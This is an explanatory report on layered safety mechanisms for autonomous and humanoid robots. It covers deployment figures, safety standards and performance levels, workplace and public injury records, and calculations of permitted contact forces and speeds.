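# Layered safety mechanisms for mass-deployed autonomous robots

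## What is being deployed and what counts as a safeguard

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves in the physical world without a person directing each action. For decades, industrial robots usually worked inside a fenced area called a workcell, and opening the gate stopped the robot. A fence cannot protect people when a robot has to hand medicine to a customer or guide passengers through a station, so the protection has to move with the robot. Engineers usually build this protection in layers, combining several kinds of safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself injure anyone.

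### Which robots, and how many

Factory arms are by far the largest group. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) put the number in operation at five million in 2025, with more than 600,000 new ones that year. Most stay in one place and repeat a programmed motion, so only some are autonomous in the sense above. Mobile robots that carry shelves, bins and pallets are the next largest group. Transport and logistics machines made up 117,000 of the almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025.

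Humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso and two arms, are still few compared with these. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000, according to *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency's report on Counterpoint's release.

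Other firms reached different totals for the first half. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Most of the gap between Counterpoint and Smart Analytics comes from two Chinese makers. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 robots from AGIBOT and more than 7,000 from Unitree, while Smart Analytics counts 8,400 and 5,900. The first-half total is therefore uncertain by perhaps 15% either way, though nobody disputes that shipments grew.

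How the robots are used is harder to establish. Counterpoint assigns more than 60% of first-half shipments to two groups of uses: entertainment and performance, and data production and research (data production means having robots perform tasks to record training data for their own software). Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics puts more than 70% in "industrial and commercial" use. The two splits are compatible only if the firms define their categories differently, which is likely, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance at an opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Counterpoint's breakdown is more informative because it is finer. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying that most humanoids remain performative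 rather than functional, which fits Counterpoint's figures.

The mix is changing quickly, though. Counterpoint attributes the third quarter's growth to service work in shops, theme parks and public transport. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, went from 4.4% of shipments in the first half (roughly 1,000 robots) to 19.8% in the third quarter (roughly 3,200). The people near a robot matter more for safety than the sector it works in, because laboratory staff know where the stop button is, while a crowd of children watching a robot dance may not.

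General-purpose robots will take longer to reach homes. The robots already common there are mostly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which are low and have no arms. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing whose robot sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes bin bags, always with a human cleaner beside it. Smart Analytics does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. It expects shipments of all humanoids to reach 500,000 by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000.

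The robots counted here as "humanoid" include some that roll on wheels, such as Galbot's two-armed S1, and others that walk on two legs. The walking robots are dynamically stable, which means they must keep their motors powered to stay upright. Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot where it is, but it makes a walking robot fall over, possibly onto the person the power cut was meant to protect.

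### One command, from camera to motor

Suppose someone in a kitchen asks a humanoid robot to bring over a cup of tea. The robot's cameras and microphone send the scene and the request to a robot foundation model, a large trained model that turns images and language into plans or movements. Some of these models write out a plan in steps (walk to the counter, grasp the cup, carry it to the table). Others, known as vision-language-action models, directly output target positions for the hands and body. Counterpoint describes a newer design that adds a world model, which predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

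The first place for a safeguard is here, before the robot moves. A plan check tests whether an instruction or plan is dangerous in its context. For example, it checks whether the tea is scalding and whether the person waiting for it is two years old. This is the only stage at which the system represents what is in the cup and who asked for it. Later stages work with positions, speeds and forces.

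The model's output then goes to the motion controller, conventional software that calculates, typically hundreds of times a second or more, how hard each joint must turn to follow the targets and keep the robot on its feet. A safety filter on this path can check each movement command and change it if it would lead to a forbidden state, such as a hand moving fast within reach of someone's face. The filter needs to know where the face is, and if it relies on the same cameras and recognition software as the foundation model, it will repeat their mistakes.

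The motion controller is followed by the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. A limit on current or speed in the drives restricts how hard the arm can push, whatever the upstream software has computed. The last layer is the robot's body. A light, padded arm with no gaps that can trap a finger does less damage than a heavy one with sharp edges, even when every onboard computer has crashed.

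A second, much shorter path runs alongside this one through a safety controller, a separate, simple computer that can stop the robot whatever its main computer commands. The controller has its own sensors, often a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object. When a person comes closer than the protective separation distance, the gap the robot needs to stop before contact, the controller brakes the robot. It has no representation of tea, cups or toddlers. Engineers keep it simple deliberately because they can list nearly every way a small fixed program and a pair of relays might fail, which nobody can do for a neural network with billions of parameters.

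Suppose the foundation model mistakes a child's hand for the cup. The plan "grasp the cup" still passes the plan check. If the filter relies on the model's interpretation of the scene, it also treats the hand as the cup. The scanner would have stopped a robot approaching at speed, but a handover requires contact range, so the designer may have muted the scanner for this task, which means switching it off temporarily on the judgement that another safeguard covers the hazard. In that case, only the limit on grip force, one of the robot's four safeguards, still protects the child.

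Some safeguards operate from outside the individual robot. Manufacturers can often halt thousands of machines remotely. They also send software to thousands at once, so a faulty update can reach every robot of a model on the same day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several safeguards or many robots together. The shared camera in the kitchen could cause the same kind of failure on a smaller scale.

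### Hazard, risk and performance level

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the international standard on the safe design of machines. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Chan mentions a humanoid nearly 1.7 metres tall. The weight of such a machine, carried high on two legs, is a hazard wherever it stands, but the same robot poses almost no risk in a locked laboratory at night and considerable risk in a nursery.

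A safety function is a specific protective action of a machine, such as stopping when a person comes too near. A safety layer is a safeguard that can prevent an accident or reduce its harm regardless of what the other safeguards do. A safeguard can be both, but padding, for example, is a layer and not a function because it performs no action. A speed limit and a person detector are two safety functions, but if both run on the main computer and stop working when it freezes, they arguably don't count as two layers.

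ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of control systems that carry out safety functions, grades those functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act. A failure that stops the robot for no reason is a nuisance and isn't counted. The last column below is an illustrative calculation that multiplies the failure rate at each level by the fleet's operating hours per year. It uses Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 humanoids and assumes that each runs 2,000 hours a year with one safety function at the given level.

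| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time to one failure | Failures a year in 38,000 robots (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 760 to 7,600 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 230 to 760 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 76 to 230 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 to 10 million hours | 8 to 76 |
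| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 to 100 million hours | 1 to 8 |

None of these failures is an injury yet. Somebody also has to be in the way before anyone notices that the function is dead.

Under the standard, the designer chooses the level a function needs by answering three questions: whether the injury would be slight or serious and lasting, whether people are exposed seldom or often and for long, and whether they could get out of the way. The mildest answers lead to level a. Frequent exposure raises the requirement by one level, little chance of escape also raises it by one, and a serious injury raises it by two. A strong robot that works all day beside a trained adult who can step back needs level d, because exposure is frequent and the injury would be serious. If the adult is replaced by a toddler who can't get out of the way, the same robot needs level e.

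The hourly figure behind a performance level covers parts that break, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that goes dead. It does not cover a working camera whose software fails to recognise a person lying on the floor, which is a serious gap for robots that run on trained models. A stopping function whose hardware meets level d can still fail to stop the robot because it never receives the signal.

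For a safeguard that rarely has to act, a more natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. A fault that stays hidden until the next test has been present, on average, for half the interval between tests, so this probability is roughly the hourly failure rate times half that interval. For example, a function at the weak end of level d, with one dangerous failure in a million hours, has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.4% if it is tested once a year (0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2). Testing the same hardware monthly reduces this to about 0.04%.

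### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which a designer should reduce risk. The designer should first remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for example with a weaker motor, a lighter arm, rounded edges, or no gaps that can close on a finger. Safeguards against the remaining hazard come second, and include fences, scanners, and automatic stops. Warnings, instructions, and the training that employers base on them come last, and under the standard, they cannot replace the first two steps.

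The steps are in this order because each depends on more things going right than the one before. The safety of a motor too weak to break a bone doesn't depend on electricity or anyone's cooperation. A scanner has to be working and mounted at the right height. A warning label works only if the reader understands it, remembers it and isn't in a hurry.

For the robots now leaving the factory, the first and last steps of the sequence, design and training, are less effective. Training reaches a warehouse crew, but not a visitor to a theme park. Design helps a good deal where the work is light, and Counterpoint reports strong demand for small humanoids in entertainment and research. But a robot that has to lift heavy boxes needs motors that can hurt someone. Much of the protection must therefore come from the middle step, safeguards. The oldest safeguard, the fence, is no longer available, and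 the second oldest, cutting the power, can make a walking robot fall on someone.

Makers, buyers and regulators have three questions to settle. Which safeguards must exist before companies sell autonomous robots widely, and which can wait? Is one good safeguard enough, or is the chance that it fails high enough to require several? Are the safeguards worth their cost, given that strict requirements raise the price of machines that might spare people dangerous work?

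## How robots have injured people so far

Nearly everything known about robot injuries comes from factories. Three American datasets cover deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims among workers, and most of the robots in them were fixed arms. The only evidence on humanoid robots around the public is a few news reports, which describe a different kind of accident.

### Deaths at work

The longest record comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research institute. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving fixed robots and seven involving mobile robots. In 32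 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The census describes the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. A jammed robot has stopped for a reason the worker hasn't yet found, and it may start again as soon as the worker fixes the problem. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 after. But the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so more detailed records may explain some or all of that rise.

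Deaths per year barely changed over the period, while annual robot installations worldwide grew about eightfold. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots work in American factories, and Layne had no count of the hours people spent near them. He also thinks the search missed some deaths, because a description might mention only a "manipulator" or an "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot), and he didn't search for those terms.

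### Severe injuries and compensation claims

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. They used reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

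This difference affects the choice of safeguard. A fixed arm comes into contact with the hands of people holding a part and the heads of people leaning in to look at it, while a cart comes into contact with people at floor level. A scanner that detects legs can protect people from a cart but miss a hand on a workbench. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and for collision avoidance that detects individual limbs. Their data exclude injuries too mild to report, and they say many of the employers' descriptions have too little detail to show what went wrong.

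The milder injuries appear in compensation claims. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) used the records of Ohio's state insurance system, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible claims, and three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076 as robot-related.

Together these claims cost $8.3 million. The median claim cost $532, but a few very expensive injuries raised the mean to $7,718. Claims from six workers who could never return to any job made up $4.07 million, or 49% of the total, and without them the mean would be about $4,000. In 85% of claims, the worker needed only medical care and took no more than a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses, and one claim was for a death.

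Many of these injuries had little to do with a robot's movements. Overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, accounts for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips for 114. Five falls in construction cost about $1.27 million, more than all 917 medical-only claims combined. In at least 202 claims the robot had no power, so no sensor or stopping function on it would have helped the worker.

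Suresh and colleagues classify three-quarters of the claims as involving collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, but that figure is probably too high. They count assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative applications, although factories have long used conventional robots for all three. If arms designed to work beside people had caused most of the injuries, claims should also have risen as those arms spread in the 2010s.

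Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that robot safety standards contributed, and the timing fits. But a shrinking factory workforce or a general fall in workplace injuries could produce the same decline. The researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Most very large employers insure themselves and so are missing from the data, which is a serious gap in a state with so many car plants.

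### Which safeguard was missing

Lockout is the usual protection for someone repairing a machine. The worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch so that nobody can restart the machine. Many workcells also have a door interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the door opens. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, describes a 2019 case in which an interlock did not protect the person inside.

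| Accident | Safeguard | Its state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker enters a die-casting workcell with the power on and the arm strikes | Lockout | Skipped | Layne |
| A laser-guided forklift restarts and crushes a worker who is removing debris from it | Lockout | Skipped | Layne |
| A worker tracing a laser fault steps into the machine and closes the door, and the arm ruptures the worker's intestines | Door interlock | Defeated by closing the door from inside | The Machine Record |
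| A worker reaches under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel rolls over his hand | Lockout, or detection of a hand near the wheels | Skipped or absent | Suresh and colleagues |
| Fixed robots sever workers' fingers | Guard, or a sensor that can detect a hand | Absent or too coarse | Sanders and colleagues |

Layne identifies the missing lockout in the first two cases, but the other entries in the "state" column are inferences from very short descriptions. Such descriptions often don't mention safeguards. In 590 of the 1,076 Ohio claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had a cage.

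In the 2019 case, the interlock may have worked as designed. It detects whether the door is shut, and engineers treat a shut door as a sign that the workcell is empty. Fences and interlocks protect people who have no reason to go in, but those who do go in, mostly to fix something, depend on their own discipline and training, which is the weakest form of protection. The Ohio data may reflect this, since at least 98 of the claims came from temporary agency workers placed in factories, who often know the site less well and get less safety training.

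Like a maintenance worker, anyone near a robot in a shop or station is within reach of a machine with its power on. Visitors don't have a padlock to keep the power switched off, and most don't know there is a switch.

### Humanoids at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, spun into a roundhouse kick and hit a boy in the stomach. There was no solid barrier, and many children were standing close by, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The boy doubled over but "was not seriously hurt", according to Shanghai Daily, quoted in The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). The robot was probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 32 kilograms.

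Nobody has established whether anything in the robot malfunctioned. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers thought it was functioning "as intended", but does so only in a subheading and doesn't name them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the exact cause as unknown. The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of Russia's state broadcaster.

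The kick was most likely part of the show, and it hit the boy because he was standing within reach. If so, no component failed, and more reliable parts would not have prevented it, because no safety function was keeping the children out of range. A fence would have kept them back, and a sensor that stopped the robot when someone came within a leg's length might also have protected them.

A more serious injury had already happened in much the same way. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, gathered around a Unitree humanoid. The robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and turned, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth, according to the mother's account of the museum's video in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches. A museum official said the operator had misjudged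 the safe distance and given the robot a wrong command. The family said there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody watching the children. They also said nobody had shown them the operator's training records or the robot's logs. The family and the operating company have since settled, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), which also cites local authorities as saying that the robot was still in rehearsal and the show had not yet opened to the public.

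In Xiangyang, and probably in Urumqi, a person triggered the kick by remote control and the robot's software carried it out. The robots were therefore only partly autonomous, so these cases are poor evidence about the dangers of robots that choose their own actions. They are better evidence about the need to keep people at a distance from robots, because a barrier protects a child whether a person or software gives the command.

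Other accidents at shows look more like malfunctions. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its programmed path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, who had soft-tissue bruising. 中国新闻周刊 reports that this show had no physical barrier either. Earlier in 2026 a G1 lost its balance and fell in front of a crowd, and its flailing limbs then bloodied a man's nose. A robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May also fell over and then began throwing kung-fu kicks, according to NDTV. Cutting the power to a standing humanoid is risky because it can fall, but that risk is gone once it is lying on the ground. A function that detects the fall and shuts off the motors would stop these movements, but in these two cases it was either missing or too slow.

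Venues decide for themselves how to protect spectators. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his park trains four regular operators, posts a safety attendant at every show and clears the crowd before any large movement. He also said the industry has no common standard, so operators don't know how much protection is enough, and anyone who can afford a robot can put on shows.

### Injuries that robots prevent

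Robots also take over work that hurts people, and injury records don't include the accidents this prevents. Suresh and colleagues cite research on German workers by Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang (2022), which found that exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. They also cite a review by Lowe and colleagues of 63 cases in which small manufacturers introduced robots or other automation to protect workers' health. They report that automation reduced the risk factors for muscle and joint disorders in most cases.

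A 5% fall in disability across a workforce could easily outweigh the injuries in the Ohio records, most of which kept the worker off the job for no more than a week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different countries and cover different kinds of harm: disability can result from years of lifting as well as from accidents. The evidence still suggests that factory robots prevent more harm than they cause.

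The benefit may take time to appear. Suresh and colleagues also point to research from developing countries in which injuries rose during the first years of robot use and fell later, as safety rules took hold. If new kinds of robot follow the same course, humanoids are now in their most dangerous years because they were introduced so recently.

The benefit carries over to some jobs more than others. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* gives examples of robots that could inspect offshore oil rigs while people stay on shore, or help nurses lift patients without hurting their backs. A robot that lifts patients might prevent many injuries even if it occasionally caused one, but a robot that dances in a shopping centre takes over no dangerous work, so every injury it causes adds to the total.

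### Why the records are a poor guide to homes

General-purpose robots are still rare in homes, so they have had little chance to injure people there. The American datasets cover only people at work and would have missed such injuries. All 41 people in Layne's census were between 20 and 64, and only ten of the Ohio claimants were 65 or older. The evidence includes almost no toddlers or frail elderly people, who are the least able to step out of a robot's way.

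Nobody has counted the hours of exposure needed to turn the known injuries into a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 humanoids performed in public in the first half of 2026. The accidents in Urumqi and Chengdu and the bloodied nose make three reported injuries. The rate would be six injuries per million robot-hours if each robot performed for 50 hours, and 0.6 if each performed for 500. Both durations are plausible, and unreported injuries would raise either figure. The trend is just as hard to judge, because 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow tenfold in 2026, and with growth like that the number of injuries could rise while the risk per hour fell.

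Reporting depends largely on chance. Employers must report severe injuries to OSHA, but a family whose household robot breaks a child's finger has no comparable duty. The Urumqi kick became known because the boy's mother posted a video. The Xiangyang case drew wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after the girl lost her teeth, when her family was still arguing with the museum and the operating company over compensation.

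## Limiting how hard a robot can hit

The girl's injury in the Xiangyang museum accident depended on the weight, speed and hardness of the robot's foot, all of which engineers can limit in advance. In this approach, called power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but its build and its limits on speed and force are meant to keep the contact from injuring them.

Low mass and padding soften a collision even when the robot's computer has failed, but a speed limit depends on a device, ideally the safety controller, that measures the speed and acts on it.

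### Free impact and clamping

In a free impact, the body part can move away, and the force peaks and drops within a fraction of a second. In clamping, the body part is trapped between the robot and a wall, a table or another part of the robot, and the motors may keep pushing after the initial impact.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets a maximum contact force for each region of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot systems, adopted these limits unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limit is twice that for sustained contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. The chest limit, for example, is 140 newtons (N) for sustained contact and 280 N, about the weight of 29 kilograms, for a brief blow.

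### From permitted force to permitted speed

The force appears only once the robot has made contact, so designers need to convert it into a speed they can enforce beforehand. The usual model is two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with effective mass m_R, approaches at speed v. The person, with effective mass m_H, stands still, and the spring is the person's flesh, with stiffness k. (Effective mass is the share of a body's mass that takes part in the collision.)

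As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). By then the pair has lost this much kinetic energy:

½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

In the model, all of that energy is now in the spring, which stores F² / 2k at force F. Setting the two equal and solving for the speed gives:

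v = F / √(μk)

Whether the robot bounces off afterwards makes no difference, as Zanella and colleagues point out, because the peak has already passed.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each body region. The chest has a stiffness (k) of 25,000 N per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an effective mass of 20 kg. The reduced mass μ is then 20 × 40 / 60, or 13.3 kg, which makes √(μk) about 577. Dividing the 280 N force limit by 577 gives a permitted speed of 0.49 metres per second, about a third of walking pace.

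The speeds below are illustrative and were calculated for the same 20 kg robot. The clamping speeds are based on the sustained force, with the body part treated as immovable, so μ is the robot's mass, 20 kg.

| Body region | Permitted force, brief / sustained (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit, free impact (m/s) | Speed limit, clamped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 / 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
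| Thighs and knees | 440 / 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Hands and fingers | 280 / 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 / 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Face | 65 / 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A free hand tolerates the fastest blow in the table because it is light enough to be knocked out of the way, but a hand trapped against a tabletop has to absorb the whole blow. The specification lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still uses a formula for a body part that can move. That formula would allow 0.67 m/s against a trapped hand, six times the figure in the table. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the official method may underestimate the risk of clamping.

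*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, under which any contact below 0.25 m/s in a reduced-speed mode counts as safe. By the formula, a 20 kg robot at that speed would press on a face with 130 N, twice the permitted force. If the rule has no exception for the head, it contradicts the force limits.

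A robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit has to move slowly enough for a collision with the face. For the Franka Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate average speed limits of 1.5 to 1.8 m/s for a blow to the trunk when it is not clamped. The limit falls to 0.10 m/s when the calculation assumes contact with the face, possible clamping and the specification's rough estimate of the robot's mass. Cameras that recognise body parts could restore much of the lost speed, but the limit would then depend on recognition software, and limiting impacts is valuable as a safety layer largely because it does not need any.

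### Mass, padding, gears and presets

Making the robot lighter raises the speed limit, but less than proportionally. Halving the effective mass in the chest example to 10 kg raises the limit from 0.49 to 0.63 m/s. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 0.28 m/s, because the impact pushes back a person who is free to move.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, ran three robot arms into a measuring device 2,250 times, with and without a soft skin. The padding lowered the force of free impacts by about 40%. In clamping, they could not separate its effect from the robots' own reaction to the collision. In some settings, the arms stayed within the force limit at up to four times the speed prescribed by the specification's formula, so the formula can be very cautious. They recommend measuring each installation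 on site.

They also extend the formula to include the energy that the padding absorbs. Padding raises the speed limit most where the body has little natural cushioning. With their example values (16 mm of compressible padding with a stiffness of 3,000 N per metre), the limit for the 20 kg robot rises from 0.12 to 0.48 m/s at the face, but only from 0.49 to 0.54 m/s at the chest.

Gears affect how hard a robot can hit because a motor's rotor adds inertia to a joint in proportion to the square of the gear ratio. A 100:1 ratio multiplies the rotor's inertia by 10,000, while a 10:1 ratio multiplies it by only 100. *NEO's Hands*, published by 1X about its own home humanoid, gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the robot's hands, compared with the 100:1 and 200:1 common elsewhere. Low ratios make a joint back-drivable, meaning a person can turn the motor backwards by pushing the joint. Someone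 whose fingers are caught may therefore be able to free them even if the robot has crashed. The drawback is that a motor of the same size exerts less force through a lower gear ratio.

Limits on speed, force and power are settings on the robot. Svarny and colleagues list two of the four presets on the UR10e, an arm sold for work beside people. The loosest allows 5 m/s and 250 N at the tool, and the second strictest 0.75 m/s and 120 N. Of these two, only the stricter preset keeps the pushing force below the limit for sustained contact with the chest, so buying such an arm does not make a workplace safe. The 2025 standard reflects this by allowing only an application, not a robot alone, to count as collaborative.

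### Where the permitted forces come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they first felt pain. The specification's pressure limits for fairly sharp edges come from those tests, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske et al., 2022). The force limits for blunt contact, including the 140 N limit for the chest, are estimates from older literature, and Behrens and colleagues call them "preliminary".

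To replace the official values, the researchers tested 112 people of working age. A pendulum struck each person slightly faster each time until the person said stop, and a hand-cranked device pinched them harder and harder until they said stop. For the chest muscle, the researchers propose limits of 110 N for impacts, based on only ten men, and 60 N for pinching. Both are less than half the official values. Using 110 N in the formula lowers the speed limit in the chest example from 0.49 to 0.19 m/s.

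Contact within these limits can still hurt. Behrens and colleagues set them at the 75th percentile, the force at which three-quarters of people would already feel slight pain, and say the official pressure limits use the same percentile. But they also cite early findings that bruising and swelling start at about three times the pain threshold. For the chest, that would be around 330 N, so a 280 N blow probably hurts most adults without injuring them, though it is only about 50 N below that level.

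Measurements also differ a great deal between laboratories. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz pressure test on eleven people with the same kind of probe. The Mainz thresholds were on average almost three times as high as theirs, and at the abdomen they were 335 N per square centimetre against 49. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, also reports results that differed considerably from earlier work, and attributes this to different contact conditions. With this much variation, the second decimal place in a calculated speed limit is meaningless.

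### Children, frail people, eyes and sharp tools

All these volunteers were of working age or at least healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues excluded people with medical conditions that could have caused complications. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), Han, Park and colleagues tested 40 healthy men. None of these experiments included toddlers or frail elderly people, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a pendulum test on either group.

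Adjusting the formula only for a child's lower weight raises the permitted speed, because a lighter body gives way more easily. If a child's chest had an effective mass of 8 kg and everything else stayed the same, the limit would rise from 0.49 to 0.74 m/s. The permitted force would have to be lowered to compensate, but nobody knows by how much. The formula also doesn't account for the blow knocking the child over. Frail adults face the same danger, since a push too weak to hurt them directly can still cause a fall that breaks a hip. Height also affects which part of the body is hit, since a robot hand at table level would hit an adult in the hip but a toddler in the face.

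The specification limits force on the face to 65 N but sets no separate limit for the eye. The face tests by Behrens and colleagues covered the forehead, temple and jaw muscle. The specification permits 150 N on the neck, more than on the chest. The doctors advising Behrens and colleagues considered the neck too dangerous to test because a blow there could damage nerves that control essential functions.

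Force limits do not protect people from sharp objects. A push of 10 N, the weight of a litre of milk, produces a pressure of 1,000 N per square centimetre through a knife tip of one square millimetre. That is 25 times the pinching limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for the jaw muscle, 40 N per square centimetre. A robot that empties a dishwasher will handle knives, and a force limit low enough to make a knife safe would also prevent the robot from lifting a plate. The robot has to keep the blade covered, pointed away from people or out of their reach.

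### A light robot for homes and a strong one for factories

A robot weak enough to be harmless cannot do heavy work. Holding up 20 kg takes 196 N at the hand, which is more than the chest limit for sustained contact. 1X's product page *NEO*, for a home humanoid, and Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), for an industrial one, describe two ways to handle this tradeoff.

| | NEO | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
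| Intended place | Home | Factory and warehouse |
| Height | 1.68 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 30 kg | 90 kg |
| Load on one arm | 8 kg | 20 kg |
| Sustained load | 25 kg | 30 kg |
| Heaviest lift | 70 kg | 50 kg |
| Covering | Soft polymer lattice over the whole body | Padding |
| Gaps that can trap a finger | None | Few |

NEO relies on its light body and the low-inertia tendons that move its joints to limit how hard it can hit. It weighs a third as much as Atlas. One arm can hold about 80 N, which is below the chest limit but above the face limit. But 1X also says NEO can lift 70 kg, more than Boston Dynamics lists for Atlas, though the two companies may define a lift differently. A robot with enough strength in its legs and back to lift that much could crush someone against a wall.

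1X lists a top hand speed of 8.0 m/s, sixteen times the limit in the chest example. Even if only 2 kg of the arm's mass contributed to the impact, the formula gives about 1,750 N on an unpadded chest. NEO's padding would reduce that force, and its software can keep the hand far slower near people, but then the protection comes from the software. 1X also gives a head injury criterion below 250. Crash-test engineers calculate this measure from the head's acceleration, so it doesn't cover injuries to eyes or trapped fingers. 1X does not state the speed or the part of the robot that the figure applies to.

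Boston Dynamics relies mainly on detection to keep people safe around Atlas. The robot pauses when someone comes within a set radius, and its padding is an additional precaution. This makes sense for a robot that must be dangerously strong to do its job, but it leaves little protection if detection fails.

### When the robot itself falls

Limits on the arms don't reduce the force from the robot's weight. Lying motionless on someone, Atlas would clamp them against the floor with up to 880 N and NEO with up to 290 N. If Atlas's centre of mass is a metre up, toppling also releases about 880 joules, and NEO would release about 250. A chest compressed to the 280 N limit stores 1.6 joules. Most of the energy from a fall would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but less than 1% of it would be enough to push the chest past the limit.

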